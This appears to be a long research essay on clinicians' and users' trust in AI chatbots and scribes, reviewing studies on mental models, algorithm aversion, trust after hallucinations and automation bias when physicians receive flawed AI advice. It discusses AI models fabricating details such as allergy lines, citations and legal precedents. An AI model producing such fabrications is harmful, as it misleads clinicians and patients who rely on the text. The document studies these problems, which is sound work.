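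Many people distrust chatbots, whatever they believe about how they work. Fortune (2024) reported on a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center and USAFacts in which about two-thirds of US adults had little or no confidence that AI chatbots and search results give reliable, factual information. The two polls can't be combined because they asked different people different questions a year apart. But someone could consistently believe that ChatGPT consults a database and that the database is full of errors.

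Interviews show that these beliefs can be muddled even among people with technical knowledge. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) studied 16 people who regularly used chatbots for search. A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system operates. Participants described how such systems work, talked aloud through four search tasks, such as identifying a mushroom or finding a substitute for a recipe ingredient, and then gave a second interview. The four chat interfaces showed progressively more about how they had produced an answer.

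Most participants knew that a language model learns from a large body of text, but few could use that knowledge to explain a particular answer. One participant said that the system calculates the probability of the next word, then described it as finding resources in a "database" and assembling a response. Eleven of the 16 were unclear about how the data, the model and their own question combined. Links to sources were popular, but most participants did not infer from them that the system had searched the web.

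Even so, these users expressed more distrust than trust and often checked answers with an ordinary web search. One compared the chatbot to an entry-level assistant whose work needs double-checking. Participants also became suspicious when an answer surprised them, even if it was correct and they knew little about the topic. That habit would be little help with the cough note, because its allergy line is exactly what a doctor expects to read.

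Degachi and colleagues recruited through their personal networks, and most participants were young designers or computer scientists with a master's degree, so the participants' caution may be unusual. It is more informative that the database idea persisted even in this group, because its members were better placed than most people to know it was wrong.

### When search habits meet a chatbot

In psychology, functional fixedness is the tendency to see an object only in its usual role. In the classic experiment, people who needed a candle holder struggled to see that a box of tacks could serve as one. Liu, Karimnazarov and White asked whether experience with older software similarly restricts how people use ChatGPT.

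The 450 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They reported how often they used chatbots, search engines and voice assistants such as Alexa. They then rated how well they expected ChatGPT to handle 18 kinds of request, from finding a known website to summarising information. Each person had up to 20 minutes for one of six tasks with ChatGPT, such as ranking three diets by their effects on health. They had to send at least four prompts, and they recorded whether each reply met their expectations.

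People who used search engines more often had slightly lower expectations of ChatGPT's ability to summarise material from the web (a correlation of −0.099) or from earlier in the conversation (−0.102). Frequent users of voice assistants expected less help with step-by-step instructions (−0.117) and with decisions (−0.101). The correlations are statistically significant but tiny. With a correlation of −0.1, one ranking accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other.

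Behaviour differed more clearly. Daily search-engine users wrote longer prompts than people who searched less than once a week (a median of 60 characters against 23), and in later turns they stayed closer to the wording of the task. They also spent longer reading each reply (a median of 61.5 seconds against 36.1), which Liu and colleagues take as a possible sign of more deliberate reading and verification. But the extra time probably reflects longer replies, because by the study's own measure of reading speed, reply length divided by reading time, daily searchers were slightly faster than the people who searched least.

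When a reply fell short of expectations, participants' next prompts were longer and used a wider range of words. Frustration seems to have made people explain themselves better. A doctor who receives a fluent fabrication would not feel that frustration and would have no reason to ask again.

The study is therefore weak evidence that search habits make people believe fabrications. It measured what participants thought ChatGPT could do and how they wrote to it, not whether they noticed false statements. In the expectations data, experience with search engines was associated with expecting too little of ChatGPT, which is closer to under-reliance than to over-reliance. The makeup of the sample is also somewhat uncertain, because the paper's text gives the share of participants who used search engines at least weekly as 85%, while the figures in its table add up to 58%.

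### The perfect automation schema and the machine heuristic

People with a "perfect automation schema", a ready-made set of beliefs about automation, expect automated systems to perform almost flawlessly. The idea came from three experiments in which nearly 275 students at Cameron University in Oklahoma searched for visual targets with help from an automated or human aid. The students favoured automated aids in questionnaires, but during the task they were more likely to neglect the automated aid than the human one. The researchers explained this contradiction by assuming that the students had expected perfection from the machine.

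*Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* divides the schema into high expectations and all-or-none thinking, the belief that a system either works or doesn't. High expectations should make people check less before they have found any errors. All-or-none thinking should make their trust collapse once they find one, because they then conclude that the system doesn't work. A doctor with both beliefs might sign the scribe's notes unread for a month, find one invented allergy line and never use it again, although 98 of every 100 statements were sound. The doctor would have trusted the scribe too much during that month and too little afterwards.

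Evidence for the two parts of the schema is uneven. In three later studies, one of them with F-16 pilots whose aircraft had an automatic system to prevent crashes into the ground, people with high expectations of automation trusted it more, but all-or-none thinking had no such relationship with trust. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, who ran an experiment with a simulated medical X-ray task, note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that recent research contradicts the earlier evidence for the schema. The schema may also fit language models less well than the aids it originally described, because someone who has read about chatbots making things up doesn't start out expecting perfection. The wary users in the interviews didn't expect it either.

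S. Shyam Sundar, a media researcher at Penn State, proposed the machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are more accurate and objective than people. People who apply it accept a machine's output without examining it closely. Anything that draws attention to the machine, such as a label or a robotic voice, can prompt them to apply it. If Sundar is right, the same statement will seem more credible when it is attributed to a computer than to a person, especially on tasks that people regard as mechanical.

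One man in the Fortune article used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would not ask it about the presidential election. "Grammar and words, that's something that's concrete," he said, whereas political judgement was not. A clinician who thought the same way might question a model's diagnosis but accept a dose or a laboratory value, because looking up a number seems like work for a computer. If the model had invented the number, the clinician would have checked the wrong part of the answer.

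The heuristic concerns what people assume before they have seen how a system performs. Unlike the schema, it doesn't by itself imply that one error will destroy their trust. A hospital introducing a new scribe could in principle distinguish the heuristic from the schema by following the same doctors before and after they find their first fabrication.

### Why fluent answers seem reliable

A chat interface complicates the machine heuristic because the machine writes like a person. In the Penn State interview, Sundar says ChatGPT can seem more trustworthy because it replies to the user's exact question in well-organised, authoritative prose. He adds that people who ask a specific question tend to assume the answer is equally specific, though it may be quite generic. Similarly, "No known drug allergies" in the cough note reads like a statement about this patient, but the model could have written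 it about almost anyone.

Fluency used to be a better cue to knowledge than it is now. A person who writes a clear, correctly spelled paragraph about the side effects of ramipril has probably studied pharmacology, since the vocabulary takes effort to learn. Doctors also judge trainees partly by how well they present a case. Neither inference works for a language model, because it can write fluently about things it doesn't know.

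Not everybody trusts ChatGPT's answers. Sundar mentions two New York lawyers whose brief included precedents that ChatGPT had made up. But the members of his laboratory's focus groups liked the conversational style and were still sceptical of the information because it came without references. They were mostly people in higher education who had heard a lot about the shortcomings of AI, and Sundar calls the sample unrepresentative.

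Experiments on numerical estimates provide more direct evidence that conversation affects reliance. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a study in which participants made an estimate and then saw ChatGPT's advice. Some saw only a number, others also saw a verbal explanation, and a third group could ask for one. Seeing an explanation or being able to ask for one made participants give the advice more weight. Overall, they gave it more weight than their own first estimate, whereas people in classic studies of advice often favour their own judgement.

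Wording alone may not account for this, because an explanation adds reasons as well as fluent prose. Participants also gave the advice less weight when the explanation suggested that the advice might be poor, so they were evidently paying attention to the content. But a fabrication usually comes with no such hint.

### What clinicians learn from their own software

Clinicians bring professional habits as well as everyday ones. They spend much of their working day with medical software, and each type supports a different inference:

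| Software | What a clinician can reasonably infer | Why this fails for generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction alerts | The prescription matched a stored rule | A model can warn of an interaction that no rule contains, or miss a real one |
| Risk calculators | The score follows from the inputs by a fixed formula | A model may supply a missing input or get the sum wrong |
| Literature databases | A listed paper exists, though it may be weak | A complete-looking reference may lead to no paper |
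| Edited reference works | Experts wrote the entry and editors reviewed it | A model can imitate the style without any review |

Literature databases may be particularly misleading preparation for judging a language model's citations. A doctor who finds a paper in PubMed knows that it exists and concentrates on whether its methods are sound. Years of this teach useful scepticism about study design but give little practice in checking whether a paper is real.

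Risk calculators encourage doctors to check the inputs. One common score for stroke risk in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, adds fixed points for age, high blood pressure, diabetes and several other factors. If the result looks odd, the doctor reviews what was entered. A language model that calculates the same score from a patient's notes might count diabetes as absent if the notes don't mention it. Simple calculators can make this error too, if they treat an empty box as "no", but the doctor can see the empty box on the screen.

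Clinicians seem to learn distrust from drug-interaction alerts. These appear when a doctor prescribes a combination that the software lists as risky, and many concern risks that the doctor already knows about or considers minor. After enough irrelevant alerts, clinicians begin to dismiss them without reading, which is known as alert fatigue. If 95 of every 100 alerts make no difference to the prescription, a doctor who dismisses all of them makes the right decision 95 times and saves time on each. Dismissing the other five may do harm, but often later and out of the doctor's sight, so the doctor's experience keeps reinforcing the habit.

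Doctors can sensibly accept what they read in an edited reference work. They open it to answer a question and find a short, confident entry that is nearly always sound. Checking the entry against the original trials would take hours and would seldom change the answer. Doctors therefore come to associate a confident style with being right.

Whether clinicians bring alert fatigue or their trust in reference works to a language model probably depends on which tool the model resembles. Doctors may trust an answer that appears in a search box and reads like a reference entry the way they trust reference works. They may dismiss a suggestion that interrupts a prescription as quickly as they dismiss an alert, even when the suggestion is right.

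Alert fatigue could even increase reliance on fabrications. A scribe's draft doesn't resemble an alert, because it saves work rather than adding it, but a banner with a reminder to check the draft for errors does. A doctor who has spent years clicking through warnings may dismiss the banner and sign the note. Doctors who are used to alerts may also be reassured when no interaction warning appears, because they tend to assume that the software checked for interactions. A generated plan that doesn't mention an interaction has not been through such a check.

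These predictions about clinicians are conjecture. The Searchlight survey sampled the general public, and Degachi and colleagues interviewed designers and computer scientists. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their crowdworkers may not represent professionals who make high-stakes decisions. Clinicians might do better than these groups because they know enough medicine to recognise some errors and are trained to judge evidence, or worse because they have spent far longer using reliable reference works.

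An experiment could help decide between these possibilities. Researchers would show clinicians the same paragraph, containing an invented detail, as a reference entry, a chat reply or a pop-up suggestion, and count how many in each group looked for the detail's source. Each format would also need a version in which every detail was true. Otherwise, if the pop-up group rejected the paragraph most often, researchers could not tell whether it had shown better judgement or would have rejected a true paragraph just as often.

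## What happens to trust when a clinician finds a fabrication?

Suppose the doctor in the cough consultation notices the invented allergy line. Deleting it is quick, but the doctor also has to decide how much to trust later notes. The doctor might lose trust in the scribe altogether and go back to typing, or might distrust only lines about things nobody discussed and continue to accept the rest. Or the doctor might be reading the notes as before within a week.

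### How much should one error count?

How a doctor should react to a fabrication depends on what they already know about the scribe. Suppose there are two kinds of scribe. A good one puts a fabrication in 1% of its notes and a poor one in 10%, and the doctor starts out 80% sure of having a good one. These figures are invented. The table shows how that confidence should change if the doctor checks every note and finds a fabrication.

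| What the doctor has found | Chance that the scribe is poor | Chance of a fabrication in the next note |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% | 2.8% |
| A fabrication in the very first note | 71% | 7.4% |
| 49 sound notes, then a fabrication in the 50th | 2% | 1.2% |

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI scribe is poor, and that a poor scribe makes errors in 10% of notes and a good one in 1%. If the first note contains an error, the chance that the scribe is poor rises to 71% (0.2 × 0.1 ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01)). If the same error comes after 49 sound notes, the scribe is still probably good, because a poor one would almost certainly have made a mistake sooner, so a doctor who abandons it at that point is overreacting.

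The 49 notes are evidence that the scribe is good only if the doctor checked them carefully. If the doctor signed them after a quick read and then happened to check the 50th, they are almost no evidence, and the chance of another fabrication is much closer to 7.4% than to 1.2%. That doctor should worry about the notes already signed, while one who checked all 49 carefully has good reason to stay calm about one error.

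An error is also better evidence about similar lines than about the rest of the note. If the scribe fills in the allergy line with whatever is statistically common, it will probably do so again the next time nobody mentions allergies. But this is little evidence about whether it records the length of a cough correctly. It is therefore reasonable for clinicians to lower their trust only in similar lines when errors have separate causes, but not when they share one, such as a bad microphone that garbles the whole consultation.

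### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence for a general loss of trust comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In five studies, participants saw forecasts from an algorithm, a human, both or neither, then chose whose future forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it over a human who forecast worse, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake, and call the resulting preference for human forecasters algorithm aversion.

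Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, describe a mixed literature in which people are averse to algorithms mainly in certain circumstances rather than in general. They group the 2015 studies with the experiments behind the perfect automation schema, as evidence of what people do after they see an algorithm err. They also cite a study in which people who imagined themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation to have an operation more often than a computer's, though they had seen neither make a mistake.

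The forecasting results may not transfer to medical text. Once an outcome is known, everyone can see how far off the forecast was, but a fabrication is discovered only if somebody checks, and one that nobody notices can't reduce trust. The participants also had to accept or reject the algorithm's forecasts wholesale, whereas a doctor can delete one line and keep the rest of the note. This difference probably matters a good deal, because Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

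Fabrications could also damage trust more than bad forecasts do, because people seem to judge a system more harshly for errors that a person would not make. A human and an algorithm can both overestimate a number, but few colleagues would write up a conversation about allergies that never took place. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that had to spot people near railway tracks. Ratings fell by about 30 points when it missed somebody who was barely visible, and by about 12 more when the person was easy to see. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier experiments in which people similarly thought a system less accurate if it failed at easy tasks than if it failed at hard ones.

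Doctors may lose more trust in an AI scribe over an invented allergy than over a missed rare diagnosis, because writing down what a patient said looks easy. A doctor who concludes from the allergy error that the scribe can't get anything right is judging it as if it were a trainee, but tasks that are easy for people are not always easy for a language model.

Experiments have had mixed results on how far people generalise in this way. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing contrary evidence. But in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), when a system was confidently wrong about one type of input, users trusted it less on that type. People may start by assuming that a system is uniformly good or bad, then learn the differences if they see enough results.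 Clinicians who rarely find out whether a line was true would have less chance to learn them.

### What users say about their own trust

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 users online from December 2024 to January 2025. They recruited participants through university channels, LinkedIn and email, and nearly all were from Germany and Switzerland. The survey had four multiple-choice questions and 11 open ones about ChatGPT. One researcher sorted the answers into categories and another checked the result.

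In a study by Ryser and colleagues, 187 of 192 participants had used language-model tools. Of these, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a significant one. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust to the context rather than mistrust the tools altogether. Many of the comments fit this conclusion. One participant relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important matters outside their own knowledge. Only two people reported using it less as a supporting tool, although others returned to Google for information.

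The percentages are less reassuring than the conclusion. About half of the users had lost some trust, and the survey can't show whether the 31% with a significant loss had become wary of particular tasks or of everything. The 49% whose trust was unchanged are also hard to interpret, because 32% of users had never met a hallucination or were unsure whether they had, and they may account for much of that group. Others had been sceptical from the start and had little trust to lose.

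Participants also sometimes used "trust" to describe a decision about checking rather than calibration. One said that they trusted the information completely if it was acceptable to be wrong, and 70–80% if it had to be correct. Higher stakes make checking more worthwhile but don't make the model less accurate, so this participant was sensibly deciding when to check.

Self-report is another limitation, because participants had to remember how much they had trusted AI before they encountered a hallucination. Some lost trust during the survey itself, when they saw its example of a hallucination. "Now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure," one wrote. That is a reaction to learning that fabrications exist, which may differ from the reaction to finding one in one's own work. The survey's results are also not broken down by occupation, so none are specific to clinicians.

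### Does trust collapse in medical studies?

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. They write that studies documented a "trust collapse" after clinicians saw errors, even when the system performed within expected bounds, but neither of the two studies they cite supports this well.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 94 student and qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. Each participant received three examinations with an AI's heatmap and diagnosis. On a scale from 0 to 5, average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. Both averages stayed above the middle of the scale. Some participants dropped out before the final rating,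 so the averages don't compare exactly the same people.

The fall in trust was probably justified as well. Rainey and colleagues deliberately used an AI that had done well in the laboratory but did badly on these clinical images. It was right on 12 of the 21 examinations, the same score it would have got by calling them all normal. In one case it was 99.3% confident in a wrong diagnosis. Participants never learned the correct answers, so they were reacting to the AI's disagreement with their own readings. Given how poor the AI was, their lower trust looks more like calibration than aversion.

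The other study, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with drug recommendations presented as coming from an AI. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so they evidently distinguished between the two. The study did not measure changes in trust, including whether an unsafe recommendation made physicians trust the next one less. Neither study used a language model, so the medical evidence for a collapse of trust after a fabrication is very thin.

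### When a true statement looks invented

A clinician can also lose trust when an output only appears to be fabricated. *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To* (Sun and Sun, 2026) describes three months in which a senior general practitioner used an AI assistant built into his hospital's office software. The practitioner, who works in Shenzhen and has more than 30 years of clinical experience, wrote the paper with a researcher at Lancaster University.

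One inpatient had a complex illness, and results were still coming in. The assistant ranked antiphospholipid syndrome, a clotting disorder, as the most likely diagnosis and acute transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, as the second. Hospital colleagues and an outside specialist favoured myelitis, and the patient received steroids. After the practitioner uploaded more of the records, the assistant cited a specific MRI finding to support its reasoning, a bright area near the lower end of the spinal cord. He did not remember this finding from the radiology reports and thought the assistant had made it up, but when he searched, he found similar wording in a neurologist's consultation note.

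The assistant had not shown which document the phrase came from, so a statement supported by the record looked the same as an unsupported one. If the practitioner had not searched, he would have counted a true statement as a fabrication and trusted the assistant less without good reason. He was still right to be suspicious, since a finding quoted in a consultation note is weaker evidence than the radiologist's own report. But the search took time, and Sun and Sun observe that it diverted effort from clinical reasoning to auditing sources.

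His other experiences suggest that he adjusted his trust case by case. The assistant worked well as a quick reminder of whether the antibiotic moxifloxacin can cause fatigue. Asked about a teenager with G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition that makes some drugs dangerous, it described the same drug as both "not recommended" and "generally safe". He treated that answer as a starting point and checked trusted drug references. But this is one experienced doctor's account of his own behaviour with one tool, and the study didn't measure his trust or how often such incidents occur. A busier or less experienced doctor might have dismissed the MRI finding.

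### Why clinicians use tools they say they distrust

epocrates' *Survey* (2026) suggests that many clinicians keep using language models after finding fabrications. The company, which publishes a clinical reference app, surveyed 519 clinicians, and roughly seven in ten used AI at work. Yet 82% of all respondents, and 89% of AI users, cited lack of trust as a problem. If exactly 70% were users, about 66% of non-users cited it. Users also raised hallucinations, inconsistent performance and documentation errors, so experience may have made them more critical without making them stop.

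The headline that clinicians "do not trust" AI is stronger than the survey question supports. A clinician can cite lack of trust as a problem while personally trusting the AI scribe to record a cough. Concerns about liability (45% of respondents, together with regulatory uncertainty) may also lower stated trust regardless of the AI's accuracy.

Clinicians who truly distrust a tool can still use it heavily, because a draft with errors can still be useful. Suppose a note takes ten minutes to write from scratch, but six to check and correct when the scribe has drafted it. A doctor who expects an error in every draft still saves four minutes. Clinicians also choose which tasks to use the tools for. Among AI users in epocrates' survey, 57% used them for documentation and 54% for research or literature reviews, but only 44% for decision support. A hospital may also have built the tool into its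 record system, in which case clinicians use it partly because it is on their screen.

A less comfortable explanation is that people who say they distrust a tool sometimes accept its output anyway. Some participants in the survey by Ryser and colleagues said they always verified what ChatGPT told them, then admitted relying uncritically on its summaries. High use and low stated trust could therefore describe clinicians who check carefully or clinicians who worry but sign off anyway. We can't yet tell from medical research which is the case. Strong and colleagues found that only 57 of the 140 studies they reviewed measured trust. Of these, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour and six compared trust with how well the system performed. They conclude that the studies can't establish how far stated trust diverges from actual reliance, or in which direction.

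### How trust recovers

Experiments on how trust recovers mostly involve predictions, and they suggest that trust returns slowly after confident errors. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, as few as five miscalibrated predictions reduced users' trust in the system over many later interactions and made them work less effectively with it.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports a more hopeful result. Participants found out how accurate the AI's predictions had been, and their trust generally rose as they watched it perform well. Trust fell after a case in which they had trusted the AI and it had done worse than they would have done alone, and their own accuracy then fell too. These analyses were exploratory, but they fit the invented example above, since a good record that people can see makes one failure matter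 less. Clinicians seldom see such a record, because nobody confirms the hundreds of accurate lines in the notes that came before a fabricated allergy.

Better models may not repair trust in proportion to their improvement. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians judged analyses of clinical cases by language models and by other physicians. They perceived models with higher scores on standard medical tests as more capable, but the increase in perceived ability shrank as scores rose. The study did not examine physicians who had lost trust after an error. Sam Ashoo, an emergency physician quoted by epocrates, believes that colleagues who encountered hallucinations and fake links in early models formed a bad first impression that is very hard to overcome. If he is right, some clinicians are judging current tools by the errors of older models.

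Too little trust can also be harder to correct than too much. A doctor who trusts the scribe too much keeps using it and may eventually find another fabrication, while one who has given it up sees no more of its notes and so can't discover that a later version has improved. The ability to edit drafts may help if it keeps doctors using the scribe after they find an error, as a similar ability did for users of the imperfect forecasting algorithms. They can then learn where the scribe is reliable, provided they check enough of its lines.

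## Do clinicians follow incorrect advice from AI?

Researchers can test for over-reliance by giving clinicians advice the researchers know is wrong. In most of these experiments, clinicians do worse than they do with correct advice, sometimes much worse. But they also often don't follow correct advice, so they don't simply do whatever the computer suggests. Nearly all of this research concerns incorrect advice rather than fabrications.

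### Deliberate errors in diagnostic advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. The other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted deliberate errors for three of the six vignettes.

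Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence on each side and sensible next steps. The group given flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% and the other group 84.9%; the adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given flawed recommendations also ranked the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

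These averages understate the effect of a single bad recommendation because they cover all six vignettes, and both groups had sound advice for three of them. If the errors had no effect on those three, the adjusted difference on the three with flawed advice would be about 28 points. The trial appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026, and NEJM Clinician, from the same publisher, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If bad advice affects only the people who read it, the difference among them would be closer to 40 points. Both estimates are rough, and they are too high if physicians who noticed an error then distrusted the sound advice and did worse on those vignettes too.

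By the same reasoning, physicians still ranked the right diagnosis first in between 54% and 62% of the flawed vignettes.

The 14 points are harder to interpret because the trial had no group without AI. Good advice may have raised the comparison group's scores above what its members could have managed alone. If physicians would have averaged 78% unaided (an invented figure), about seven points of the 11.6-point difference between the raw averages would come from help that the other group missed, and only about five from the errors in its advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial also had no untrained group. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial shows that trained physicians could still be misled, but not whether training made them less susceptible.

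The groups were also small, with 22 physicians in each. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, lists 50 participants rather than 44, and six missing people could affect the result in a trial this size.

### How often would clinicians have been wrong anyway?

A physician and an AI can independently give the same wrong diagnosis, because a difficult case can mislead both. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to measure this overlap in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened and kept updating a list of likely diagnoses. The physician could see the list in about half of the consultations, chosen at random. In the rest, the assistant still produced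 the list, but the physician could not see it.

When the assistant's leading suggestions were wrong, physicians who could see them agreed with one of them in 55.8% of consultations. Physicians who could not see them still arrived at the same wrong answer in 38.8%. Roughly 70% of the agreement in the assisted consultations would therefore probably have happened anyway, so the agreement rate in those consultations alone overstates the assistant's influence.

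Cusacovich and colleagues rightly describe the remaining 17 points as possible over-reliance, since the evidence is weak. The odds of agreeing with a wrong suggestion were about twice as high when physicians could see it, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.89 to 5.19, so the true effect could be a fivefold increase or no increase. Only 13 physicians took part, so the lack of statistical significance is not evidence of safety.

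Overall, the assistant seems to have helped. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the correct one in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. Assisted consultations took 10.7% longer. The comparison favored the assistant because unassisted physicians could not look anything up. The authors' affiliations also include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, although the authors published their data and code.

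The errors in this study arose naturally, and natural errors tend to occur in cases that are hard for everyone. Researchers who plant errors can put them in cases that most physicians would otherwise get right, so bad advice has more chances to turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Does experience protect clinicians?

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that a new AI product had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated the product and used no language model. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

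Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, ran a similar test with output from a language model. Twenty radiology residents assessed 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, described in words without images. ChatGPT-4 Turbo had written the cases, and two radiologists had reviewed them. Each case came with the model's estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation. In half of the 300 evaluations, the estimate was deliberately wrong, typically by about 41 percentage points. The residents then recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

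Both studies compared groups with different levels of experience:

| Readers | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |
| Residents in years 1–3 (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
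| Residents in years 4–5, after a breast-imaging rotation | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.4 |

Within each study, the more experienced readers were less likely to follow wrong advice. But the residents in years 4 and 5 resisted it far better than the very experienced radiologists, so years of practice can't fully explain the difference.

Some of the difference is probably due to how hard the advice was to check. A resident who recognised the described findings as typically malignant could see that a low risk estimate did not fit them. Radiologists had to interpret the mammogram itself before they could judge the suggestion, and neighbouring BI-RADS categories can be hard to tell apart. They had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Festor and colleagues found that intensive care physicians would have stopped most unsafe drug recommendations, which fits the same pattern if an unsafe dose is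 easier to recognise than a misread image.

The junior residents did have some doubts about the wrong estimates. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI was 4 when the estimate was right and 3 when it was wrong. The senior residents' median fell from 5 to 1. In Lee and See's terms, the junior residents' trust had poor resolution, because it fell when the estimate was wrong but not far enough to prevent bad decisions. In malignant cases, they chose the correct management in 92% of evaluations when the estimate was right and only 48% when it was wrong. Each of those percentages comes from only 25 evaluations, and this study also lacked a group without AI.

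It is less clear whether experience affects how much clinicians gain from correct advice. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases before and after getting help from language models. The benefit did not differ significantly between intermediate and senior physicians (P = 0.10), but the study may have been too small to detect a difference, and it included no junior physicians. Experience could be a disadvantage when the AI is right, because Dusunceli Atman and colleagues cite evidence that senior clinicians sometimes dismiss a correct alert that conflicts with an impression they have already formed.

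Physicians also follow bad advice from people. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians eight cases with advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. According to Sánchez, incorrect advice reduced diagnostic accuracy about as much under either label. The machine heuristic would predict a larger effect for the AI label, but the result suggests that these physicians, many of them relatively inexperienced, had trouble judging the advice itself.

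Missing advice can mislead experienced readers as well. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to flag, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This supports Karraz and Shahin's idea that clinicians are reassured when a system flags nothing, though the study was small and its designers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

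### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In most experiments, participants make a decision on each case and never learn what happened to the patient. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked whether physicians would correct a faulty AI if they could see the results of treatment. In two experiments with a total of 223 physicians, an AI system classified fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine, although all the patients were equally sensitive. The physicians treated the patients one at a time and saw each outcome. In the first experiment, the medicine was moderately effective for both groups.

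Patients in the two groups did equally well, which was enough to reject the classification, but physicians struggled to learn this from the outcomes. They did not need to distrust AI in general or know how the system worked to notice it.

Suppose the label "highly sensitive" implies that 80% of patients will recover with a medicine, but the true rate is 50%. If five of the first ten patients with this label recover, that result is about nine times as likely under the true rate as under the implied rate (0.5¹⁰ against 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵). A physician who keeps count would therefore have reason to seriously doubt the label after ten patients.

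People may not keep count of outcomes. When a patient the AI labeled "highly sensitive" fails to recover, a physician can attribute it to bad luck, since no medicine works for everybody. When the next one recovers, the label seems right. Each outcome alone is compatible with the AI's label, so a physician can see the error only by looking at the total. This explanation is speculative, but it suggests that outcomes would be more useful if somebody added them up.

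The finding also gives less reason to hope that clinicians will learn from experience how much to trust AI. Participants in these experiments saw the result of each treatment, and the same faulty rule had classified every patient. In an ordinary clinic, patients differ in many more ways, outcomes may take months to appear, and the doctors who made the decisions never learn of some of them. The experiments used a classification system rather than a language model, though a written diagnosis could create similar expectations about a patient.

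### Correct advice that physicians leave unused

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found little sign that access to GPT-4 considerably improved physicians' work. The study randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without GPT-4 on up to six vignettes based on real patients. Both groups could use resources such as Google and UpToDate, a clinical reference work. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference was two points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, so physicians with access to it should have scored much higher than those without if they tended to follow its answers.

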